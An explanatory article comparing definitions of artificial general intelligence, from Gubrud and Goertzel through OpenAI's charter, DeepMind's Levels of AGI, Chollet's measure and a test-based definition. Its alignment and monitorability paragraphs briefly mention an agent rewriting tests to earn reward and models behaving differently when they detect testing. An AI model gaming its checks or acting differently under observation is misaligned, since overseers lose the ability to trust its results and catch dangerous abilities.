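# Artificial general intelligence: definitions, the pace of progress toward it, and why developers urge caution

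## What is artificial general intelligence, and why does its definition matter?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches people across most or all mental tasks, such as drafting a contract, proving a theorem or learning an unfamiliar trade. Several large technology companies are trying to build one. Nobody has a test for it that all sides accept, and the term's meaning has changed over time. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, a September 2026 article for *Scientific American*, George Musser observed that by some older definitions AGI arrived several years ago, while by others current systems still lack essential faculties.

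The word "general" distinguishes AGI from narrow systems, such as chess programs. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could search through chess positions very quickly, but it could not write a letter or even play draughts. For decades, most of the successes in AI were narrow in this way. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* lists chess, medical diagnosis, forecasting and driving as tasks that machines came to do well, each within its own domain. A general system would apply what it had learned in one domain to others, and take on tasks it was not built for.

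### Where the term came from

AI research aimed at generality from the start. Emily Bender (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence* that John McCarthy coined the term "artificial intelligence" in a grant proposal he wrote with Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a two-month summer project at Dartmouth in 1956. The four conjectured that a machine could simulate every aspect of learning and intelligence. Human-level machines did not follow, and by the 1990s funding and confidence had collapsed more than once. By then, a researcher who still spoke of building thinking machines risked being seen as a "nutcase", as the AI researcher Ben Goertzel told Musser.

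The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" comes from outside AI research, in Mark Gubrud's *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a paper about arms races prepared in 1997 for a conference on molecular nanotechnology. Gubrud was mainly worried about self-replicating factories that could multiply a country's weapons within days, but he saw AI as a second route to the same danger. He argued that people limit the scale of war and industry because they tire, make mistakes and resist orders, and that a general replacement for the human brain would remove that limit. He therefore defined advanced AGI as systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed", that can reason with general knowledge, and that can fill essentially any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind. The main criterion is whether the machine can take a person's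 place in the work, and OpenAI's definition of two decades later is similar.

Goertzel had not heard of Gubrud's paper when, around 2002, he and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI". In the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) interview *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), he explained that he thought the title too provocative because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, a former employee of his who later co-founded DeepMind, proposed "Artificial General Intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel gives two reasons for not using "strong AI", the name that the futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred. Its opposite, "weak AI", seemed needlessly dismissive of programs as good as Deep Blue. Philosophers also already used "strong AI" for the idea, which Goertzel attributes to John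 Searle, that a system which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. The book came out in 2005 by Goertzel's account (IBM dates it to 2007), and an annual AGI conference followed from 2008.

Goertzel was never entirely happy with the name AGI. He conceded that no real system is totally general, because each will be better at some problems than at others. "Intelligence" has no settled meaning either, and Legg and a co-author collected more than 70 definitions of it. In an introduction to the young field, Wang and Goertzel treated the precise definition of AGI as part of what the field had to study. Researchers can work with an open definition, but it is much harder to work with once companies put the term into mission statements and contracts.

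When OpenAI launched in 2015, it wrote of "human-level AI", a phrase that critics quote in AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology*. In April 2018 it adopted a charter centred on AGI, as The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* (2018) reported. The charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* uses a looser wording, "generally smarter than humans". These definitions set different bars, because a system without hands might be smarter than everyone alive and still be unable to do much of the work that people are paid for.

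OpenAI's emphasis has since moved. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the company's principles in *Our principles*. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) reports that his statement focuses less on a future AGI than the charter did, and more on who holds power and who gains from automation. In a June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) still gave its mission as ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

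Some critics think the vagueness of "AGI" suits the industry. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* argues that definitions of AGI mostly follow the economic arrangements of the people trying to build it. Bender denies that even "artificial intelligence" refers to a coherent set of technologies. Someone can accept much of this criticism and still want to know what a particular system can do, which doesn't depend on what the system is called.

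### How developers make and test a model

The systems now under discussion are mostly large language models and their descendants, which handle images, sound and computer code as well as text. Such a model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, and training means adjusting them.

Pretraining is the first and largest stage. Developers run enormous quantities of text and other data through the model, which predicts what comes next at each point. An algorithm compares each prediction with the actual continuation and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct continuation more probable. It repeats this trillions of times. Good predictions can require much more than grammar, as when a textbook sentence breaks off just before the result of a calculation, or a detective story breaks off before the name of the murderer. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president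 at Google, told Musser that this makes next-word prediction unlike the single tasks on which engineers train chess programs, since a model that has mastered language will accept an open-ended range of requests.

A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions. Post-training trains it to do both. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and also use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm makes the kinds of attempt that scored well more likely. This method works especially well where a computer can check the result, as it often can in mathematics and programming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international team of researchers, improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques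 applied after the initial training, such as refining a model for specific tasks and letting it use more computing power while it produces an answer. People in the industry call the most capable models at any given time "frontier models".

An agent is a model set up to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools such as a browser or a code editor, whereas a chatbot returns an answer and stops. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a website is slow. The model produces a command to open the server's records, and the surrounding software runs the command and feeds back the result. The model then produces the next command, perhaps to change the code and then to test the change. The loop runs until the agent finishes or the engineer stops it. In a test, this surrounding software is called the harness. It can affect results a good deal, so a score reflects both the model and its harness.

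Most claims about progress rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several hundred bugs from real software, each with a test that a correct fix will pass. Fixed tasks let researchers compare models, but they become less useful over time. Test questions leak into training data, which inflates scores. Once every leading model gets nearly everything right, the benchmark is saturated and no longer shows which model is better.

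Six developers come up most often in the debate about AGI: OpenAI; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind, where Legg still works; Meta; Elon Musk's xAI; and Microsoft AI, the division that trains Microsoft's own models. These developers publish many of the measurements that others use to judge their systems, and they usually release a new model with a table of their own test scores. They have the best access to the model and the most detailed records, but they also have products to sell. Independent groups run tests too, though often on terms the developers set.

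### Neighbouring ideas

Superintelligence is an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all mental tasks. Musser distinguishes how broad a system is from how good it is, two scales that people tend to confuse. The first large language models, for example, were general but barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator has superhuman skill in one narrow area. AGI requires breadth and roughly human skill, while superintelligence requires much greater skill. The researchers who adopted the term AGI expected machines to surpass the human level, which Goertzel calls "an arbitrary point".

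In ordinary use, "AGI" and "superintelligence" have become interchangeable. Agüera y Arcas complains that many people who say "AGI" now mean superintelligence, or are asking whether a machine has a soul. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the United States Marine Corps University, uses "artificial general intelligence" as another name for superintelligence, which it describes as an intellect that greatly exceeds human abilities in every domain of interest. Anyone who reads OpenAI's charter with that meaning in mind will misread it, because a system could meet the charter's definition by outperforming people at most paid work and still fall well short of such an intellect.

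Whether a system is conscious, meaning that it feels like something to be that system, is a separate question. Gubrud wrote in 1997 that the systems he described need not be "conscious" or have any other quality that their work did not require. OpenAI's definition does not depend on consciousness either.

Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems do the work of producing more capable AI systems, which then do that work better. Gubrud also described this possibility. He wrote that machines with human-level knowledge and reasoning could work as engineers on their own improvement, and he connected the idea with Vernor Vinge's "technological singularity", a point past which nobody can foresee events. If AI systems ever did most of this work, the number of human researchers would no longer determine the pace of progress.

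Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. This is difficult because training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, and the score only approximates what people wanted. For example, an agent rewarded when a program passes its tests may learn to rewrite the tests.

Monitorability is how well people or other software can tell what a model is doing and why. Many current models write out reasoning before they answer. Developers search that text for warning signs, but it may not accurately reflect how the model reached its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* says that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed until after release.

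### One system, two verdicts

Suppose Ana and Tom spend a month with the same AI system and agree on every fact about it. It answers questions in any subject, and writes software and drafts contracts about as well as a competent professional. It learned to do this from more text than a person could read in a thousand lifetimes.

Ana agrees with Agüera y Arcas that generality came with language, so she thinks AGI has existed for years. He and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced its arrival in a 2023 essay. Tom sides with Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, who told Musser that a truly intelligent system would be more compact than a person and would learn better from far less reading. Tom therefore thinks AGI does not exist yet and that a larger model of the same kind may not bring it closer. If a survey asked for the date of AGI's arrival, Ana would name a past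 year and Tom might say 2045. They define AGI differently, so an average of their dates would combine answers to different questions.

They will also disagree about which rules apply. OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does, the company will stop competing with that project and start assisting it. It gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. Suppose a careful rival built the system that Ana and Tom have been using. Ana would conclude that OpenAI should already have started helping the rival, while Tom would conclude that the time to help may be decades away. Under the charter's own definition, the answer depends on what share of valuable work the rival's system will soon do better than people, and therefore on whether plumbing and nursing count.

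The definition can also have financial consequences. Tech Policy Press describes a leaked agreement in which Microsoft and OpenAI measured AGI by whether a system could generate $100 billion in profit. That measure is precise, but profit depends on prices and competitors, so a system could meet the threshold without any change in what it can do.

Developers can also write a rule that avoids the term, such as a capability threshold, which is a stated level of ability at which a developer must have particular safeguards in place. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Ana and Tom could apply a threshold of that kind together, since it depends on one dangerous ability and they already agree about what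 the system can do.

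## Which definitions judge a system by what it can do?

Ana and Tom disagree partly because Tom cares how a system acquired its abilities. Under a performance-based definition, that doesn't matter. Testers give the system and people the same work and compare the results, and a small program counts for as much as a large one that does the job equally well.

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI by what it can do, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Anyone applying this definition must first decide how to interpret almost every word of it.

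### The charter's definition, word by word

"Most" could be measured in tasks, hours or wages, and the answers would differ. Routine customer emails take up many hours at low pay, while a merger lawyer's time is expensive, so a system that took over the emails would score well by hours and badly by wages. "Systems" is also plural, and a translation program, a coding agent and a tool for reading X-rays might together do a large share of paid work without any one of them being general.

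"Highly autonomous" is a matter of degree. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, follows the OECD in treating autonomy as the ability to operate without human intervention or guidance. Feng and colleagues, whose scale it compares with others, argue that developers can design a system's autonomy independently of its capability. For example, a company could require a system that can do most paid work to ask permission before every step. Whether the charter's definition covers that system depends on whether "autonomous" describes what it could do or how the company has set it up.

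The plain meaning of "work" includes physical labour, so a system without a body would have to outperform people at nearly everything else. Many people read the term more narrowly. A guest on Science Friday's *What Is AGI* explained that developers add the caveat "cognitive tasks" to exclude jobs like reroofing a house. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, a Google DeepMind paper, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) inferred that OpenAI did not mean to include robotics, because it closed its robotics division in 2021. This is weak evidence of what OpenAI meant, since the division closed three years after the definition was published.

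Morris and colleagues liked the charter's focus on results, but they doubted that economic value covers all of intelligence. Artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may show up in the economy only indirectly, for example through book sales or a chief executive's success.

### The "Levels of AGI" grid

"Levels of AGI" proposes replacing a single threshold with a grid of performance and generality. It reviews nine existing definitions and draws six principles from them. A definition should concern what a system can do, not the process inside it, so consciousness is not a requirement. It should measure both generality and performance. It should cover cognitive tasks, including "metacognitive" ones such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but should not require physical ones. Demonstrating an ability should be enough, even if the system has not been deployed. The test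 tasks should be ones that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score. Lastly, a definition should mark stages of progress, as the levels used for self-driving cars do.

The grid's rows show performance relative to people, and its columns separate narrow systems from general ones. The placements of the examples come from the paper and are approximate.

| Level | Compared with people | Narrow systems | General systems |
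|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | No comparison | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
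| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved (artificial superintelligence) |

"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question. To rate a system's written English, a tester would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. A system gets a general rating when it reaches that level on most cognitive tasks, though it may do better on some. As of September 2023, "Levels of AGI" rated the leading language models Competent at short essays and simple coding but still Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and factual accuracy, and so classed them as "Emerging AGI" overall.

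The paper does not define "most" as a specific number of tasks. It gives the likely share as "a very high percentage", though probably not all. It proposes no benchmark, but includes the concession that nobody can classify systems unambiguously without one.

This may be why later placements are few and imprecise. When Morris and colleagues revised the paper in September 2025, they renamed Level 4, previously "Virtuoso", but kept the 2023 placements. *How Far Are We From AGI* (2024) used their principles for a three-level scale and put that year's best systems on the lowest level, "Embryonic AGI". *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adapted their grid but found it hard to pinpoint the exact stage of that period's language models. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with the tests and frameworks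 that researchers have proposed, including "Levels of AGI", and found no empirical test that the field generally accepts.

Google DeepMind researchers have since proposed a way to develop the missing benchmark. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) suggest testing systems on ten mental faculties and plotting each score against those of a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. That is an easier comparison group than skilled adults. They show profiles only of hypothetical systems, and they say that good tests of learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition are still largely missing.

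The grid can be used to compare rival definitions. Morris and colleagues put Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's claim that AGI has already arrived at Emerging, and most other formulations at Competent. They matched OpenAI's charter with Exceptional, the 99th percentile, because they read it as a threshold for replacing labour. That level seems too high. An employer who wants to replace a clerk needs a system better than the clerks she could hire, few of whom are in the top 1%. Morris and colleagues themselves expect job displacement to become a serious risk one level lower, at Expert.

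Autonomy has a separate scale, since a capable system does not have to run unsupervised. At Level 0, people do everything themselves. At Level 1 the AI is a tool for routine sub-tasks; at Level 2, a consultant that takes on a substantial role when asked; at Level 3, an equal collaborator; at Level 4, an expert that leads while people give guidance; and at Level 5, a fully autonomous agent. Greater capability makes the higher levels feasible, but designers and users still choose which level to use. Someone who wants to learn a task, for example, might prefer a tool even when an agent is available.

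### Legg's lower bar and Amodei's higher one

Shane Legg, who helped create the grid, also has a simpler definition of his own. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), he described "minimal AGI" as an agent that can do at least the mental tasks an ordinary person can usually do. He had set the same bar in an earlier interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. He argued that a system meeting only a lower bar would fail at things we expect of anybody, while a much higher bar would exclude many people, whom we do consider generally intelligent. He reserves "full AGI" for a system that covers the whole range of human thought, including devising new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

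Legg would test for minimal AGI in two stages. The system first takes a battery of perhaps thousands of tasks for which typical human performance is known, and a single failure disqualifies it. If it passes, a team gets a month or more to look for an ordinary cognitive task it cannot do, and may examine the system's internals. If they find nothing, Legg would call it AGI for most practical purposes. As of December 2025, he thought no system would pass. He said systems were weak, for example, at learning new skills over a long period, as a new employee does, and at visual reasoning, such as working out that a distant blue car is bigger than a near red one.

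Legg's definition therefore requires less skill than the Competent level but allows fewer gaps. A typical adult cannot write software, so a minimal AGI would not need to, but it would have to do everything that nearly everyone can. He dislikes purely economic tests for the same reason. Mustafa Suleyman, now head of Microsoft AI, once proposed asking an AI to turn $100,000 into $1 million, and Legg objected that a trading program might do that and nothing else.

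Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, sets a far higher bar and prefers the term "powerful AI". His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* calls AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype" (quoted in *Comments on "Machines of Loving Grace" by Dario Amodei*). He repeated his definition in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) because he thinks a discussion of risk should begin with the level of AI it concerns.

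Amodei sums up powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He describes it as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and able to prove unsolved theorems and write extremely good novels. It can use everything a remote worker can, including video, a mouse and a keyboard. It independently completes tasks that take days or weeks, asking for clarification when it needs to. It has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. Its developer can run millions of copies, which work separately or together, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

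A system may meet some of these conditions long before others. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reported that AI systems had helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture. That is directly relevant to the theorem-proving in Amodei's list, but according to the same article, human researchers still set the agenda and supplied the initial strategies. A result in mathematics also doesn't establish that a system can do Nobel-level work in biology or work alone for weeks. The number of copies depends on how many chips a company owns, so Amodei's definition describes an industry's resources as well as a model's abilities.

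### The definition in the Microsoft contract

For several years, the meaning of "AGI" had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. Willison (2026) traces their arrangement in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, starting in July 2019, when Microsoft invested in OpenAI and became its preferred partner for selling "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would lapse once OpenAI achieved AGI.

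The $100 billion figure became public in December 2024, when The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI and Microsoft would treat AGI as achieved only when OpenAI had systems that could generate the maximum total profits it owed its earliest investors, including Microsoft. Those profits came to about $100 billion, an amount that was not based on any estimate of human ability.

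In October 2025 the companies changed the procedure so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified a declaration or through 2030, whichever came first. The announcement gave no measure for the panel to use. In February 2026 the companies said that the contractual definition and the process had not changed.

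Two months later they dropped the idea, and the published terms use fixed dates where the earlier ones had AGI. OpenAI (2026) announced in *The next phase of the Microsoft OpenAI partnership* that Microsoft would have a non-exclusive licence through 2032, and that OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took that phrase to mean the AGI clause was gone, and The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* also reported that it was.

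### An office system that needs checking

A system could do 60% of desk tasks better than the median worker in each job, such as drafting letters, reconciling accounts and assessing insurance claims, but still need a person to check every result before it goes out.

Whether the system does "most" work under the charter depends on whether physical labour counts. Suppose desk work earns 60% of a country's wages, and the tasks the system does well earn 60% of that. Its share of all paid work is then 0.6 × 0.6, or 36%, which is not "most". If physical labour doesn't count, its share is 60% and it meets that part of the definition. It still fails the autonomy requirement, unless the checks are company policy and the system could work without them.

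On the grid, the system is Competent at 60% of desk tasks, a majority but well short of the "very high percentage" that Morris and colleagues had in mind. Overall, it probably remains an Emerging AGI, in the same cell as the ChatGPT of 2023. If its work is checked because it makes mistakes that a competent worker would not, its performance is lower than it looks. Morris and colleagues similarly refused to call the 2023 models fully general because their code and mathematics were not reliably correct. If the work is checked only because the law requires a human signature, the checks have no bearing on the system's level. Autonomy is a separate matter, and a firm that has every result checked is probably using the system as a consultant.

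Legg would want to know about the other 40%. The median accountant is much better at accounts than a typical adult, so the system could lose to accountants and still match a typical adult. It might pass his first stage. More likely it would fail at something ordinary, such as learning an office's filing habits after a month of correction, and one such failure would disqualify it. The system falls far short of Amodei's standard, because beating a median claims assessor is much easier than outdoing Nobel laureates, and a system whose every result needs review cannot work alone for a week.

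The profit test could give the opposite result. If checking takes ten minutes and the task used to take an hour, the customer saves fifty minutes of labour on each task. If enough offices bought the system, it might well generate $100 billion in profit. The later expert panel would have had to choose among these readings.

### Does the definition measure the machine or the economy?

If the law changed to let insurers pay claims without a human signature, the office system would handle more work alone the next day, even though nobody had altered the model. Prices can also distort the count. Once a machine translates for almost nothing, translation makes up a smaller share of economically valuable work, so the machine's ability to translate counts for less.

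Morris and colleagues raise this objection to the charter. They think that measuring a system's economic value implies deploying it, and that firms may leave a capable system unused for legal, ethical or social reasons. Poor design can also leave capabilities unused. They rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert but thought it might be only Competent in practice, because most people could not write prompts that produced its best work.

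Defenders of outcome-based definitions can answer that governments have to deal with outcomes. A labour ministry planning for unemployment needs to know which tasks firms have handed over to AI, and gains little from learning that an unused system could have done more. It is also doubtful that anyone can measure the machine alone. Burnell and colleagues recommend testing whole systems, including their tools, because developers often don't disclose the parts and may be unable to separate them. They accept the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on the software around it. They also think tests of mental faculties need to be supplemented with tests in real deployments, which help predict economic effects.

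This answer works well for policies on jobs and wages but badly for rules that must take effect before any harm occurs, because sales and employment figures arrive only after release. Testers can partly solve this by giving a system a sample of real paid jobs before release, under the conditions workers face, and comparing its results with theirs. The charter's wording does not rule this out. But testers would still have to weight the jobs by economic value, so the ability to help someone design a pathogen would barely count, because hardly anyone is paid to do that.

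## Which definitions judge a system by how it learns and thinks?

Tom objected to how much the system had needed to read, and some researchers build a similar concern into their definitions. They judge intelligence by how well a system copes with unfamiliar surroundings, or by how little practice it needs. Others check whether it has each of the mental abilities that psychologists have identified in people. All of them still judge the system by its behaviour, but they choose tasks that single out learning, memory or reasoning.

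### Universal intelligence

Long before he described "minimal AGI", Shane Legg looked for a definition of intelligence that didn't mention human beings. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from informal definitions by psychologists and AI researchers, defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in many kinds of environment, and then turned this definition into an equation.

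An environment, in their sense, is anything that responds to an agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward. One of their examples is a game in which the player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will eventually notice and change her guess. Almost any game, exam or puzzle fits this description. The equation adds up an agent's results over all of them:

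Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

Here π is the agent and Υ, the Greek letter upsilon, is its universal intelligence. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones.

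Legg and Hutter chose these weights to express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence. Nearly everyone would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits those four numbers and continues with 58, but an examiner would mark that answer wrong. Legg and Hutter wanted their measure to favour agents that make the simpler guess, at least on average.

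Suppose E held only two environments. In a switching game, the agent earns reward by doing the opposite of what it did last time, and the shortest program for this is 3 bits long. A small board game needs 6 bits. (Real programs would be far longer.) The weights are then 1/8 and 1/64. A flexible agent expects a reward of 0.9 in the switching game and 0.3 in the board game, while a board-game specialist expects 0.2 and 1.0. A plain average gives both agents 0.6, but their universal intelligence differs:

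- Flexible agent: 0.9/8 + 0.3/64 ≈ 0.117
- Specialist: 0.2/8 + 1.0/64 ≈ 0.041

The flexible agent scores nearly three times as high. Legg and Hutter similarly rank Deep Blue below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have worked well. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well, but chess is one complicated environment with a tiny weight.

Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Anyone who finds a 500-bit program for an environment knows that K is at most 500. To show that it is exactly 500, they would have to rule out every shorter program, but some of those run forever, and no general method can identify all the programs that never stop. Legg and Hutter suggested approximating Υ by generating environments at random, testing the agent in each, and weighting the results by program length. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledged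 that building a practical test this way "is not straightforward". The AGI Society lists a related proposal, the Anytime Universal Intelligence Test by José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe, which also generates interactive environments automatically and can accommodate agents that work at very different speeds.

The weights also depend on the programming language, which is set by the "reference machine", an idealised computer that runs the programs. Suppose a different machine has a built-in command for the board game, so that the board game now takes 3 bits and the switching game takes 6. The flexible agent's score falls to 0.9/64 + 0.3/8 ≈ 0.052 and the specialist's rises to 0.2/64 + 1.0/8 ≈ 0.128. This reverses the ranking, although neither agent has changed. One machine can run a translator for the other's programs, which limits the change in K to at most the translator's length. But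 even a 10-bit change multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024. Legg and Hutter concede that rankings can change, but they expect the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents if the reference machine is simple. They had no elegant way to pick one.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The weights therefore need some other justification, and the toy case shows how much depends on them.

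### Chollet's efficiency measure

Agents that learn quickly tend to score somewhat higher on universal intelligence, since an agent that spends a long time experimenting may miss rewards. The measure doesn't adjust for what the agent knew at the start. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made that adjustment central in his 2019 paper *On the Measure of Intelligence*. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks differ from what it has already encountered. His reason was that developers can get a system to almost any level of skill at a fixed task by writing expert knowledge into the program or training it on enough examples.

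Imagine that Lena and Reza both win 60% of their games of a regional card game against the same opponents. Lena's family has played it every evening for ten years. Reza learned it last week and has played thirty games. A tournament organiser would rank them equally, but Chollet would rate Reza as the more intelligent learner, at least on this evidence. If the organiser changed the rules, Reza would probably get back to 60% sooner than Lena. His thirty games would be less impressive if he were already a bridge champion, because much of his apparent speed would come from skills he already had.

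In simplified form, Chollet's measure divides the difficulty of the generalisation by the sum of prior knowledge and experience, then averages the result over many tasks. He defines these quantities using Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate them exactly either. As a practical substitute, he designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle gives a few worked examples of a rule, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. Chollet tried to require only knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as how to count and that objects persist. An organisation called ARC Prize runs the later versions. According to the AGI Society, it aims to measure progress towards systems that acquire new skills efficiently, and warns that a near-perfect score on its latest test would not prove that a system is AGI.

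Chollet's definition captures Tom's complaint better than any other, but it is hard to apply to a language model. Pretraining on a large part of the internet clearly counts as experience if the skill is writing English, but it looks more like prior knowledge if the skill is solving a puzzle that nobody has published, and testers have no agreed way to measure that knowledge. Comparing models with people raises a similar problem, because people are born with abilities that evolved over hundreds of millions of years.

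Someone who needs a contract translated has no reason to care how many contracts the translator has read. Learning efficiency matters when the task is new and examples are scarce, as in a new job or an unusual emergency. A developer who reports only a skill score leaves out evidence that would help predict how the system will handle such tasks.

### A definition drawn from human intelligence tests

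*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and strong as those of a well-educated adult. Its choice of abilities is based on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, which underlies most of the major intelligence tests for people. Psychologists developed the theory by giving people many tests and looking for groups of tests on which scores rise and fall together. It arranges abilities in three layers, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and visual processing in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom.

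Hendrycks and colleagues turned the broad abilities into ten domains worth 10 percentage points each, and they define AGI as a score of 100%. They scored two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025.

| Domain (10 points each) | An example of what it tests | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Knowing that a glass bottle breaks on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Finding the typing errors in a passage | 6 | 10 |
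| Mathematics | Solving algebra and calculus problems | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Judging whether a shopper knows that the crisps in a sealed can are mouldy | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Adding a number to a list and then reversing it | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Recalling an address from earlier in the day | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Listing uses for a pencil; not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
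| Visual processing | Telling which flat shapes fold into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribing speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reacting quickly to a colour | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Both models scored zero on every part of long-term memory storage. A tester might ask the model how a story they shared the day before ended, or ask it to format a balance sheet according to a standard they discussed that week. A model's parameters normally stay fixed while people use it, so they retain nothing from yesterday's conversation. Developers work around this by giving the model very long inputs or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that long inputs are expensive and do not scale to work that builds up context over days or weeks, and that looking up facts is no substitute for learning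 from experience.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so we can learn little from these scores about the best systems of late 2026. An August 2026 copy of Hendrycks and colleagues' project website still lists scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Legg and Hutter had objected to this general approach in 2007. Intelligence tests are informative about people because those who do well on them usually do well at many other things. A computer program could earn a respectable score with a bundle of specialised routines for number series, shapes and verbal analogies, yet be nearly useless outside the test. Hendrycks and colleagues partly meet the objection by defining their domains through tasks instead of a fixed set of questions. They tell evaluators to rephrase questions or use similar but different ones, and to adopt better tests as these appear. This makes it harder for a developer to train a system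 for the test, but it also means that two careful evaluators could give the same system different scores.

### How an average can hide a missing ability

A system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in long-term memory storage has an average of (9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90%. A second system that scores 90% in every domain has the same average, but only the second could learn a colleague's preferences over a month. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example. They warn that a 90% system with no memory storage would have a form of "amnesia", and recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

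A system missing one ability would still not count as AGI, because that requires a score of 100%. The average is misleading mainly when people read it as a measure of how much progress remains. The memory score didn't change at all in the two years when the average rose from 27% to 57%, a pace that might otherwise suggest AGI was less than three years away.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, replaces the plain average with one that penalises imbalance. A plain average adds the scores, so a strength can make up for a weakness, whereas a geometric mean multiplies them, so a single zero brings the result to zero. Fourati calculates a range of averages from lenient to very strict and then averages those. On this measure, GPT-4 falls from 27% to 7% and GPT-5 from 58% to 24%. The 58% is the total from an earlier version of the scores.

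One of his intermediate figures is a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5. GPT-5's profile contains a zero, which would make the mean zero, so he replaced that score with a tiny positive number. A number a million times smaller would have given about 4%. His stricter measure does show the imbalance, but the exact percentage depends on choices that can't be settled by facts about intelligence.

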